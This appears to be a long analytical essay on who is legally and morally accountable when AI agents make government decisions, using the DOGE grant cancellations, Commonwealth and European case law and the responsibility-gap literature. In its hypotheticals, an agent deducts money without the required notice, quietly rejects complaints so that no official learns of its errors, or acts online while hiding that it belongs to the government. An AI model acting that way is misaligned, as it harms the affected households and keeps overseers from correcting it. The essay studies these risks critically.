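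Jurisdiction may be the ruling's most vulnerable point. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote in a 2025 Supreme Court emergency order about research grants, thought that a trial court like McMahon's probably could not hear challenges to the cancellations themselves. McMahon distinguished that case because its claims rested on the Administrative Procedure Act and not on the Constitution. In a related case, Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports that the court ruled in August against a freeze on other grants but said that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out.

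The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still undecided in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, told grantees that the government had to comply in the meantime and urged them to file for reinstatement by 13 July. In August, according to the Clearinghouse, McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the restored money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers were entitled to fees from it. Some grantees may therefore end up paying a little towards those fees.

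### What happened to the officials

The plaintiffs sued Fox, Cavanaugh, DOGE's acting administrator and the NEH's acting chairman in their official capacities. Such a suit in effect targets the office, so the person does not pay. The notices had gone out under McDonald's name, and McDonald was a defendant when the case began. By the time of the judgment, Wolfson was acting chairman and had replaced McDonald as a defendant.

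The judgment awarded no damages and penalised no individual. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs had asked for sanctions over lost messages. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused sanctions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

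The officials did have to explain themselves. In December 2025 the judge overruled the government's objections to depositions, in which the other side's lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. In March 2026 she let the plaintiffs post videos of the DOGE depositions online because they concerned "public officials acting in their official capacities" (Law360, *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*, 2026). Fox and Cavanaugh therefore gave an account in Bovens's sense and faced the mildest of the consequences he describes, a damaged public image.

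The lawsuit did less to hold their superiors to account. The president, whose orders the two men said they were applying, was not a defendant. Neither was Steve Davis, the DOGE official whom Cavanaugh described as effectively his manager. In July 2025, the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed NEH programmes and staff cuts, leaving only those about the cancelled grants.

### The evidence for each finding

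The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. They did not show how the grants were chosen or that ChatGPT was involved. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. She based her main findings on these documents and the depositions.

| Finding | Spreadsheets and prompts | Emails | Depositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE cancelled grants for a link to DEI | The ChatGPT prompt; columns headed "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale" | An email saying the only grants spared were those that seemed not to conflict with the administration's priorities | Cavanaugh said a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list |
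| DOGE cancelled grants for their link to Biden | A list titled "Biden Grants" | Cavanaugh's email sending McDonald the list | McDonald said the aim was a "clean slate" |
| DOGE sorted grants by race, religion and sex | Fox's search terms; ChatGPT's reasons | None of importance | Fox said he ran the terms through every description and agreed with ChatGPT's reasons |
| Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications | None of importance | None of importance | Both men said so |
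| DOGE made the decisions, not McDonald | Fox's lists of grants to cancel and keep | McDonald's "it's your decision"; NEH officials' emails telling grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards | Cavanaugh said he and Fox had rejected McDonald's advice; McDonald could not explain some of the choices |

The government's lawyers formally admitted facts that supported several of these findings, including that Fox had not given ChatGPT a definition of DEI. An agency has to admit or deny such facts whether a person or a machine did the work, so this kind of evidence would still be available if an AI agent had made the decisions.

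In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained the internal documents or questioned anyone, McMahon held that they would probably win on free speech, but she was not persuaded that they would win on DOGE's lack of authority. Ten months later, after they had obtained the documents and taken depositions, they won on both. This suggests that the authority finding needed much more than the public facts, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of the documents from that of the depositions.

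### If an agent had done everything

Suppose someone had instead given an agent the executive orders, the NEH's grant files and an official email account, and told it to carry out the orders. The agent chooses the criteria, reads the applications, cancels the same 1,400 grants and sends the notices. Suppose too that the agent keeps a complete log and that the government hands that log over, which is a generous assumption given the 27 documents.

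The finding that DOGE cancelled grants for their perceived viewpoint on DEI would very likely still stand. McMahon wrote that the spreadsheets' titles and columns were enough to establish it, and an agent's log would likewise record the test it applied and the result for each grant. A more capable agent might read every application and leave the whaling museum alone, but selecting grants by viewpoint more accurately would still be viewpoint discrimination. The reasons in the log might not be what actually led the agent to an answer, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. But that would matter little if the log showed that a "Yes" on DEI led to cancellation.

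The equal protection finding would survive if the agent had openly sorted grants by race or sex. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply the same test whatever its motives, so a list of search terms like Fox's would be enough. An agent might leave no such list. If it had cancelled an unusual number of grants about Black history, the plaintiffs would have to prove that somebody intended to discriminate, and a log of the agent's steps might contain nothing about what its operator wanted. Fox supplied this kind of evidence himself when he was asked why a cancelled grant for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which Black people were murdered during Reconstruction, counted as DEI. He said that it was "focused on a singular race". He also said that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race. A log would show that no such instruction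 was given, but a lawyer would have to ask the operator whether the risk had occurred to them.

The finding about the Biden administration would be harder to support. The log might show only that the agent had looked at grants awarded since 20 January 2021. Biden took office that day, but one of the executive orders also told agencies to identify grantees funded for DEI work since that date. The agent could have taken the date from the order, without selecting grants because they were awarded under Biden. In the real case, the title "Biden Grants" and McDonald's talk of a clean slate made the political meaning clear. Without evidence like that, the plaintiffs would need to question whoever gave the instruction.

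Written records can also mislead, and questioning witnesses can correct them. On 31 March Fox emailed McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this". Anyone who had only the email would reasonably have suspected that the pressure came from the White House. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald along. His answer is not conclusive, because he had reason to protect his superiors, but the plaintiffs could at least question someone about the email.

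The finding that DOGE made the decisions depended most on several people being involved. McDonald wrote his most damaging email because he disagreed with Fox about which grants to cancel. If an agent had done the work, there might have been no disagreement and no email. But if a DOGE employee had started the agent, the log would probably show whose account was used, and the plaintiffs could still argue that DOGE had no authority.

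If McDonald had started the agent himself, or approved its list with one click, his claim to be the final decider would have been much harder to disprove. The plaintiffs could still have questioned him. In his actual deposition, he could not say why a grant to add 200 entries to an encyclopedia of Virginia survived while others that mentioned inclusiveness did not, and the judge took such answers as a sign that he had not made the decisions himself. A chairman who had left the choice to an agent would probably be just as unable to explain it. But no other person, like Fox or Cavanaugh, would have decided in his place, and the court would have to rule on whether the chairman had made a decision.

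## Whose decision is it in law when no official made it?

Before a court can review or undo what an AI agent has done, it has to decide whether the act counts as the government's. This is separate from whether any individual must pay for the harm or can go to prison for it, which mostly depends on what the person did, knew or intended.

When an agent makes a wrong decision, the state generally remains responsible for reversing it, even though no official is personally liable. If the person affected seeks compensation, the state can often avoid paying too. A leader who gives an agent an unlawful order usually remains personally liable, although US presidents are a large exception.

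All of this assumes that people know the government acted. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that an agent could act online without revealing that it belongs to the government. If such an agent hacked a rival politician, for example, it might be hard to trace the attack to the government.

### Does a machine count as the minister?

British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", who cannot personally decide every visa application or benefit claim. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in 1943, when a food company called Carltona challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had ordered it. The company lost, and lawyers now call the court's reasoning the Carltona principle. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's alter ego, so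 the official's decision is the minister's own. Because the official is not a delegate, this avoids the general rule that someone Parliament has told to decide may not pass the decision to somebody else.

Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, tied the principle to accountability. The minister had to answer to Parliament for whatever officials did under his authority, and for choosing an official too junior for the job. One could extend this to machines fairly easily, since a minister who put an unsuitable agent in charge of overpayments would answer for choosing it, as he would for an unsuitable clerk. But it is not obvious that software can be a minister's alter ego, because the officials Lord Greene had in mind could use their own judgement in the minister's place and explain afterwards how they had done so.

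Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, warned in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that nobody can assume the Carltona principle extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers software. He thought officials should first ask whether they have the legal power to make decisions this way at all. This may not matter much when an official uses AI as an aid, but it does when people stay out of individual cases, as in end-to-end execution. The lecture is not binding on courts, and Sales expected that judges would have to settle the point. Sinclair (2025), in *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, also lists Carltona among five doctrines that automation is likely to engage.

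Some decisions fall outside the principle. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The statute required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, but a junior minister had done so instead. Since the law did not let a junior minister make that order, it would not have let an AI agent make it either.

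When a statute gives the minister a discretion, the rule against fettering is another obstacle. Whoever holds a discretion must be willing to consider the individual case, and acts unlawfully by following a policy blindly. Sales thought it might therefore be unlawful to use a system that the holder of the power does not oversee. To be safe, a human would have to show meaningful oversight, including the authority and competence to change the result. Sales was thinking partly of programs that apply rigid criteria. An agent that can read a household's letter about a back payment is less rigid, so the fettering objection may be weaker against it, but the delegation objection is stronger because more of the judgement is left to the machine.

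If British courts refuse to extend Carltona, a department that used an agent will have acted without legal power, and the people harmed could ask a court to cancel its demands for that reason alone. In the overpayment example, this might invalidate all 10,000 demands, including the 9,600 correct ones, so a government has good reason to pass a statute before it switches the agent on.

### The tax letter that was not a decision

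In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia allowed the tax office to disown a letter that a computer had generated in its name. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the debt with both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The office later cancelled only a very small part of the interest and claimed the rest.

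All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them held that the office had never decided to cancel the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their test as two elements, a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter was a manifestation, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

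Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He argued that an agency should not be able to renounce a letter because it differed from what the officer thought, any more than if a typist had made the mistake. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare, since departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind lies behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, and the tax office has since sided with the majority, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

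Applied strictly, the majority's test would mean that an agent working end to end never makes a decision, because no human reaches a conclusion about any case. But the majority described the test as a general statement that might not suit every issue, and in their case a human was considering the request while the machine only produced a letter. A court could distinguish a system that an agency had deliberately set up to decide.

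The test also affects some households worse than others. If an agent demands money and a court finds that nobody made a decision, the agency has no basis for keeping the money, although the household may have trouble using an appeal route that requires a "decision". If the agent tells a household that its debt is cancelled, the same finding lets the agency collect the debt. So the people most at risk from the majority's reasoning are those who relied on something a machine gave them by mistake.

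### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

A legislature can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr cited one such provision in Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Australian social security law has another, which lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Secretary's control" and treats each result as the Secretary's own. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation.

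These provisions give a court or tribunal something to review, and they stop an agency from arguing that nobody decided. But parliaments wrote them with calculating programs in mind. Lawyers may dispute whether an agent is under the Secretary's control if she sets its goal and it chooses the steps. They may also dispute whether the officer who keeps it running is responsible for its operation if a supplier can change the underlying model overnight. Courts would probably say yes to both, because saying no would leave a large part of the benefits system without a legal basis. But the British statute makes the officer responsible for the computer, and that officer may still be unable to explain or defend a particular household's demand.

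Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the data-protection limits on significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. In return, organisations must generally tell people about such a decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. The Act does not give ministers authority to hand these decisions to a machine, so it leaves open whether they have that authority.

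### Discretion in Germany and Austria

Germany limits automation by the kind of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act fully automatically, but only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This can cover a fee set by a fixed table, but not a decision about whether repayment would cause hardship, which is the sort of judgement for which a government might want an agent. Social benefits have their own rule, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic process would have missed, such as those in a letter explaining a back payment.

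The German federal government planned to put a bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act to cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to the *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (Bundesregierung, 2026). One aim of the bill is to make deemed approval the rule rather than the exception. Under deemed approval, an applicant automatically gets a permit if the authority doesn't answer in time. Under German law, an approval can therefore already take effect when no one has decided on it, though it benefits the applicant and the authority had the chance to refuse.

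A 2026 draft law in Austria would give a broader permission for automated decisions. At present a human must approve every written decision, even one that a computer prints in bulk, or it has no legal effect. This rule comes from ordinary legislation, not the constitution. In 1987 the Constitutional Court held that a decision need not be traceable to a particular person's mental process, which is close to the opposite of the majority's view in *Pintarich*. The decision must, however, be attributable to an authority that has a "determining influence" over the automated process. The draft law would build on that ruling, according to its explanatory notes (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*).

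Under the draft, the highest authority in each field would list the matters suitable for full automation. Matters involving discretion could still qualify, especially where officials could decide in advance how to exercise it. For a rule-based program, an official's approval of the system would be enough, because the rules fix every outcome beforehand and each decision can therefore be traced to the authority's will. The drafters recognized that this reasoning does not fit machine learning, since officials often cannot predict or reconstruct a particular result. They would require documented testing, enough technical understanding to make a well-founded forecast of the results, and new tests and approval after changes. A system normally could not keep changing its own method while in use.

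People could refuse automated treatment at the start. They could also object afterwards, which would cancel the automated decision and replace it with one made by a human. The later government bill would require authorities to publish which matters they automate, according to Parlament Österreich.

These conditions would be hard to meet with an agent that has a broad goal. Its operators may know how often it makes mistakes but be unable to predict how it will treat a particular household. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, from the digital-rights group epicenter.works, accepts full automation for low-risk, rule-based mass procedures but argues that the reform makes too little allowance for how differently language models work. The Austrian Bar, ÖRAK, makes the more basic objection that the draft attributes automated decisions only to "the authority", when final responsibility should lie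 with a human. A court can use "determining influence" to identify which institution to hold to a decision, but the Bar complains that this does not identify anyone inside the institution.

### The American argument about delegation

American courts review "agency action". The Administrative Procedure Act defines this term broadly, to include orders and sanctions, and does not mention a mental process. The debate in the United States has been about whether an agency may delegate its power to software at all.

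In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that machine learning fits comfortably within existing law. People still choose the algorithm's objective and must state it mathematically, which makes it more precise than many of the instructions Congress gives to agencies. They added that courts distrust delegation to private parties partly because those parties have interests of their own, which algorithms do not have.

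Later critics thought this understated how much of an agency's judgement goes into the software. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies adopt policy choices when they buy machine-learning systems, often without the public deliberation that administrative law expects. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron went further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argued that Congress gives agencies power because of their expertise and flexibility, so an agency that hands its judgement to software weakens the case for giving it that power.

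Coglianese and Lehr's argument is harder to apply to AI agents, because an official can give an agent a goal in ordinary words and nobody has to state it mathematically. The case law does not settle the matter either. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that agencies may normally delegate to their own subordinates but need clear permission from Congress to delegate to outsiders. An agent running on a contractor's model is not clearly a subordinate or an outsider. Courts may well treat it as a tool and look for the official who chose to use it, as the judge in the grants case did with ChatGPT.

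### Suing a US official for damages

Winning damages from a US federal official personally was difficult long before AI. If an employee commits an ordinary wrong such as negligence at work, a 1988 statute makes the United States the defendant instead. The main way to sue the individual is to allege a violation of the Constitution. In 1971 the Supreme Court let Webster Bivens seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home unlawfully. It allowed two more kinds of "Bivens" claim, in 1979 and 1980, and has refused to add any since. Under *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a court must reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create it.

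One of the refusals came in *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), where people who had wrongly lost disability benefits sued the officials responsible for the hardship they had suffered before winning their appeals. The Supreme Court held that Congress had provided an appeals system and that judges should not add damages to it. In a federal programme, the 400 households would be refused damages for the same reason, whether a person or an AI agent had sent the demands.

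Even where a Bivens claim exists, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a senior official is liable only for their own conduct, not for what subordinates did. A cabinet secretary who had given an agent a lawful goal would say that the agent's misreading of it was not their own conduct. The household also could not sue the agency or the software company under Bivens, since the Supreme Court has ruled out both.

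State and local officials are more exposed to lawsuits, and states run many American benefit programmes. Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while acting under state authority. Officials can plead qualified immunity, which protects them unless the right was clearly established at the time. A right can be clearly established even though few courts have ruled on AI agents. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients have been entitled to a hearing before the state stops their benefits, and an official who knowingly set an agent to stop benefits without that hearing would struggle to argue that the law was unclear.

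Cities and counties have no qualified immunity under section 1983, but they are liable only for their own policies and customs. An agent might help the claimant, because a written instruction that it applied to every household is easier to prove as policy than the habits of fifty caseworkers.

The past effects of personal liability are also easy to exaggerate. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014), a study of civil rights cases against American police officers, found that governments had paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered. Replacing officials with agents would still matter, because plaintiffs would lose people they could name and question, but in most cases those people would not have paid. O'Keefe and colleagues treat immunity, indemnification and section 1983 as open questions for research on government AI.

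### When the state does not pay either

A government's liability for damages often depends on the fault of one of its employees, so removing employees from a decision may reduce the government's liability as well as theirs.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims against the United States for the negligent or wrongful acts of government employees. An AI agent is not an employee, and the Supreme Court does not allow claims under the act without fault. The claimant therefore has to find a person who was careless in choosing, instructing, testing or supervising the agent. Many of those choices may fall under the discretionary-function exception, which protects decisions that involve judgement and are open to policy considerations, even when an official abuses the discretion. The exception seems to cover decisions about how much testing to pay for before launching a programme.

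The exception does not cover an employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule, because that employee had no choice to make. If an agency's own rules require a test on 500 real files and the staff skip it, the household can argue that nobody had discretion to skip it. Detailed internal rules could therefore make an agency more liable, which gives it a slightly perverse incentive to keep them vague.

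In Britain, a claimant must also show that a human was careless, though for a different legal reason. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the Crown is liable for wrongs that its "servants or agents" commit, but generally only if the injured person could have sued the servant or agent. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, since nobody can sue it. Showing that the decision was unlawful is not enough, because English law gives no general right to damages for unlawful administrative decisions, apart from some human rights claims.

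British ministers and civil servants have no general immunity like those of American officials. A person can sue them for misfeasance in public office, but must show that they meant to injure someone, that they knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or that they were recklessly indifferent to both the illegality and the probable harm. Serious and wilful abuse of a public role is also a crime, misconduct in public office, which a bill introduced in September 2025 proposed to replace with two statutory offences. Both rules can hold individuals responsible, but only if they had a guilty state of mind.

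### The 400 households in court

Suppose the agent makes the back-payment error and also takes the minister's call for "reasonable cost" as a reason to deduct the money without writing to households first, though the minister wanted neither.

The households can get the demands reversed almost everywhere. In Britain and Australia, the social security statutes treat the agent's decisions as the minister's or the Secretary's, so tribunals can correct them. In Germany, the authority would have to consider the evidence of the back payment, and under Austria's draft, each household could insist on a human decision. In an American welfare programme, the missing hearing would probably be enough for a court to stop the deductions. The agent's misreading is not a defence for the government in any of these places, because people can challenge a decision that rests on a factual error or skips a required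 step, whether or not anyone intended it.

This still helps less than it seems to. Each household has to notice the error and appeal, and a challenge to the whole programme may be harder. Sales wondered whether claimants would have to prove that an entire automated system was flawed, and noted that they might need expert witnesses and access to its code. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that agents could act before a court has time to intervene, leaving people to seek remedies afterwards that are difficult to get from the federal government. Refunding the deducted money later does not undo the harm to a family that missed its rent in the meantime.

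On the day the programme starts, probably no individual is liable for anything. The minister gave a lawful instruction. The person who configured the agent may have been careless, but carelessness alone is not misfeasance, and it is not enough for most crimes.

An official who learns of the error while the programme is running can become personally liable. If forty households send in payslips in the second month, and an official reads them and lets the deductions continue, a British court could find that the official was recklessly indifferent to whether the deductions were lawful. An American state official who knew that people were losing benefits without a hearing would find it harder to claim immunity. A record of who received which warning may therefore matter more to individual liability than a record of who switched the agent on.

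But in an end-to-end programme the agent also handles the complaints. If it reads the forty payslips, rejects them and tells nobody, no person ever knows what they would have to know to be liable. American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. Prosecutors could use this rule against a minister who had ordered the agent to keep complaints away from him, but not easily against one who never asked about them. For this kind of harm, it is nearly true that personal liability disappears.

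### When the order itself is unlawful

Suppose the minister tells the agent to collect only from districts that voted for the opposition. The agent follows the instruction correctly and the minister intended the result, so the absence of human subordinates does not help him. Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone who is not to blame. If an adult sends a small child to steal, for example, English courts convict the adult as the principal offender. A US federal statute similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A court might not need these rules for an AI agent, because it could regard the agent as a tool like any other.

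Prosecutors would still have to prove a specific crime. The main US federal offence, depriving people of their rights under official authority, requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. An instruction in the agent's log would be strong evidence of that, perhaps stronger than the memory of an official who was present. In Britain, the minister could face both a misfeasance claim and a prosecution for misconduct in public office. A prime minister who gave the same order would have no special immunity.

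American presidents have been immune from damages claims over their official acts since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982). In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court added criminal immunity, which is absolute for a president's core constitutional powers and at least presumptive for other official acts. Unofficial acts have no immunity. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the authority and functions of the executive branch. Courts may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors may not use immune official acts as evidence of other crimes. A president's order to a benefits agency would probably count as an official act, whatever the motive, so even a perfect log of the order might never reach a jury.

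Presidential immunity from prosecution covers only the president. Prosecutors can charge people who carry out a president's unlawful order, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that subordinates know a later administration might do so. A president can pardon them for federal crimes, but only openly and before leaving office. If an AI agent carries out the order end to end, there may be nobody to charge or pardon.

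Usually, someone could still be prosecuted. A cabinet secretary who passed on the order does not share the president's immunity from prosecution, and engineers who adapted the agent knowing its purpose might be accomplices. Courts could still stop the deductions, as they can stop any unlawful agency action, and Congress could impeach the president. But if the president gave the order directly to an agent that was already running, there might be no one to prosecute, even if a court cancelled every demand.

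## Is anyone morally responsible for what an autonomous agent does?

The law does not determine whether any person is morally responsible for what an agent does. A president may deserve blame even if prosecutors cannot bring charges, and an agency may owe refunds even if nobody in it behaved badly. Philosophers have argued about the question since 2004, mostly with weapons and robots in mind. Experiments cannot settle it, because the dispute is largely about what blame requires.

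Two versions of the overpayment programme help to show where the positions differ. In the first, engineers told the minister before the launch that about 3% of the 10,000 demands, or 300, would be wrong, and he went ahead. In the second, the agent passed every reasonable test, but then a payroll company changed the format of its records. The agent began to read one-off back payments as monthly wages and sent 400 wrong demands. Nobody had seen such a system make that mistake before.

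### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harmful act only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has both control over a learning system's particular act and the ability to foresee it.
3. So nobody deserves blame for that act.

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with ordinary machines, we hold people responsible for what they could control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This principle is hard to apply to a machine that learns while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the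 lift will eventually keep overall waiting times as short as possible, but could not have predicted what it would do that day. Nor could an engineer simply remove such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

This argument only partly fits government AI agents. A supplier may freeze an agent's underlying model before the agency starts using it, so that the agent does not learn from its cases. The agent can still be hard to predict, because nobody wrote its rules line by line and it will process cases that nobody tested. But an agency can run a frozen model on thousands of old cases before using it on anyone, so officials can foresee more than the lift's manufacturer could.

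Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that if the programmers warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. Even without a warning, programmers cannot control a system that really makes its own choices, any more than parents can control their children after they leave home. But the commander did not choose the target either, and punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because in a just war somebody must be able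 to answer for the people killed.

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict it, using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap arises when the machine chooses its targets in some stronger sense. An agent that misreads a back payment is much more like a stray shell than like the aircraft Sparrow imagines, which acts knowingly. So the case for a gap in the overpayment programme must rest mainly on Matthias's point about control and foresight.

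### The retribution gap and rule by nobody

A government can use the law to deal with some of the consequences of a gap, by paying victims from an insurance fund or making a company liable without fault. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that punishment is harder to arrange. He claimed that people who suffer a harm look for a guilty person to punish. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires, and their makers will often not have been malicious, reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

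Danaher supports the psychological claim with experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and base the punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. A strict believer in just deserts could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nothing is missing. Danaher agrees, but worries that people whose desire to punish goes unsatisfied may punish a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want punishment to depend less on retribution.

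Scapegoating looks the likelier of the two dangers, because people seem to have little trouble finding a human to blame. In three studies with 1,153 participants, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of AI systems that made harmful decisions. Participants who thought a machine could be a suitable target of blame blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The studies show whom people blame, which may have little to do with who deserves it. In a benefits office, the blame could easily fall on a low-level reviewer.

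In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described a similar problem in government. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because its offices form a system so intricate that no one can be held responsible for what it does. She thought this could be the most tyrannical form of rule, since the people who suffer under it have no one to ask for an answer. An agent that finds, decides and enforces 10,000 cases fits her description more closely than the bureaucracies of her time did.

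But Arendt did not accept it as an excuse. She had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and presented himself as a small part of a large machine. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she replied that a court tries a person, not a system, and can ask a man who says he was only a cog why he became one and why he stayed one. The agent version of the overpayment programme has no human cogs to ask, but one could put much the same question to the minister who set it up.

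### Why sceptics doubt that there is a gap

Many philosophers reject the second premise or say that it does not support the conclusion. They mainly argue that a person can control a risk without controlling how it turns out. A builder who throws rubble from a roof into a busy street controls the risk to passers-by, even though he does not choose whom it hits. Likewise, the minister cannot decide which households will receive wrong demands, but by deciding whether to launch the programme, he decides whether any will.

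Matthias considered a similar reply, with nearly the same number. He says in a footnote that even if we know that 97% of lifts run very close to their best performance, this does not rule out errors, and so does not help to answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the minister could not tell from a 3% error rate whether the demand sent to a particular household was wrong. But the minister made one decision about 10,000 households, and the error rate was the information he needed to make it. Matthias's point is about blame for a single demand, so it does not answer the sceptics, who are asking who is to blame for running the programme.

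Having control over a risk doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy. A health minister who approves a vaccine may know that a few people will have a bad reaction, but usually deserves no blame when they do, because the risk was worth taking. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that the person who deploys an agent is answerable for what it does than for the claim that this person did something wrong.

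Foresight is also hard to judge, because it depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Anybody can foresee that something will go wrong in a large programme, and if that were enough, ministers would deserve blame for nearly every failure. They would deserve blame for almost none if they had to foresee the error in one household's file. Thompson's rule is that senior officials need only have foreseen that mistakes of the kind that occurred were likely. This is a reasonable compromise, though people will still disagree about which mistakes are of the same kind.

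Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. Pessimists, who want to restrict or halt autonomous systems, and optimists, who want to bridge the gap, both assume that it exists. Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to take in new machines. His *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) discusses how far people can hold the machines themselves responsible, and Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what purpose blaming them would serve. Blaming an agent might at least express that the households were wronged, and engineers could then correct the agent. But the households would still not have heard from anyone with the authority to take their money or give it back.

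Another objection is that saying a machine "decides" anything is a category error. On this view, a decision is a choice that someone makes for reasons and can defend, while software only produces an output, so the only decisions in the programme are those of the people who built, bought and launched it. This is a good reply to Sparrow, whose argument requires the weapon to choose in a strong sense. It is less effective against Matthias, because his argument works even if the machine decides nothing, as long as no one controlled or could foresee the output.

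Sceptics also suspect that the gap is a convenient excuse. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, says the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels, so a weapon's creators can share it with military and civilian superiors. A ministry has a chain of command too. When a programme fails, a dozen people may have chosen, tested, funded or approved the agent, and the problem may be deciding how much responsibility each of them bears.

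Those shares could be small, however. Danaher notes that large teams build sophisticated robots and that no member controls the final product, which is the problem of many hands again. Part of that problem gets easier when an agent carries out a policy end to end, because fewer officials are involved, but many of the remaining contributors then work for companies outside the government.

### Answering without being at fault

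The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he shrugged and drove on as a bystander might. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Maximilian Kiener uses the case to set out what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. He resolves it by arguing that people can be morally answerable for a harm without being at fault. Kiener (2025) develops the idea in a book and applies it to AI.

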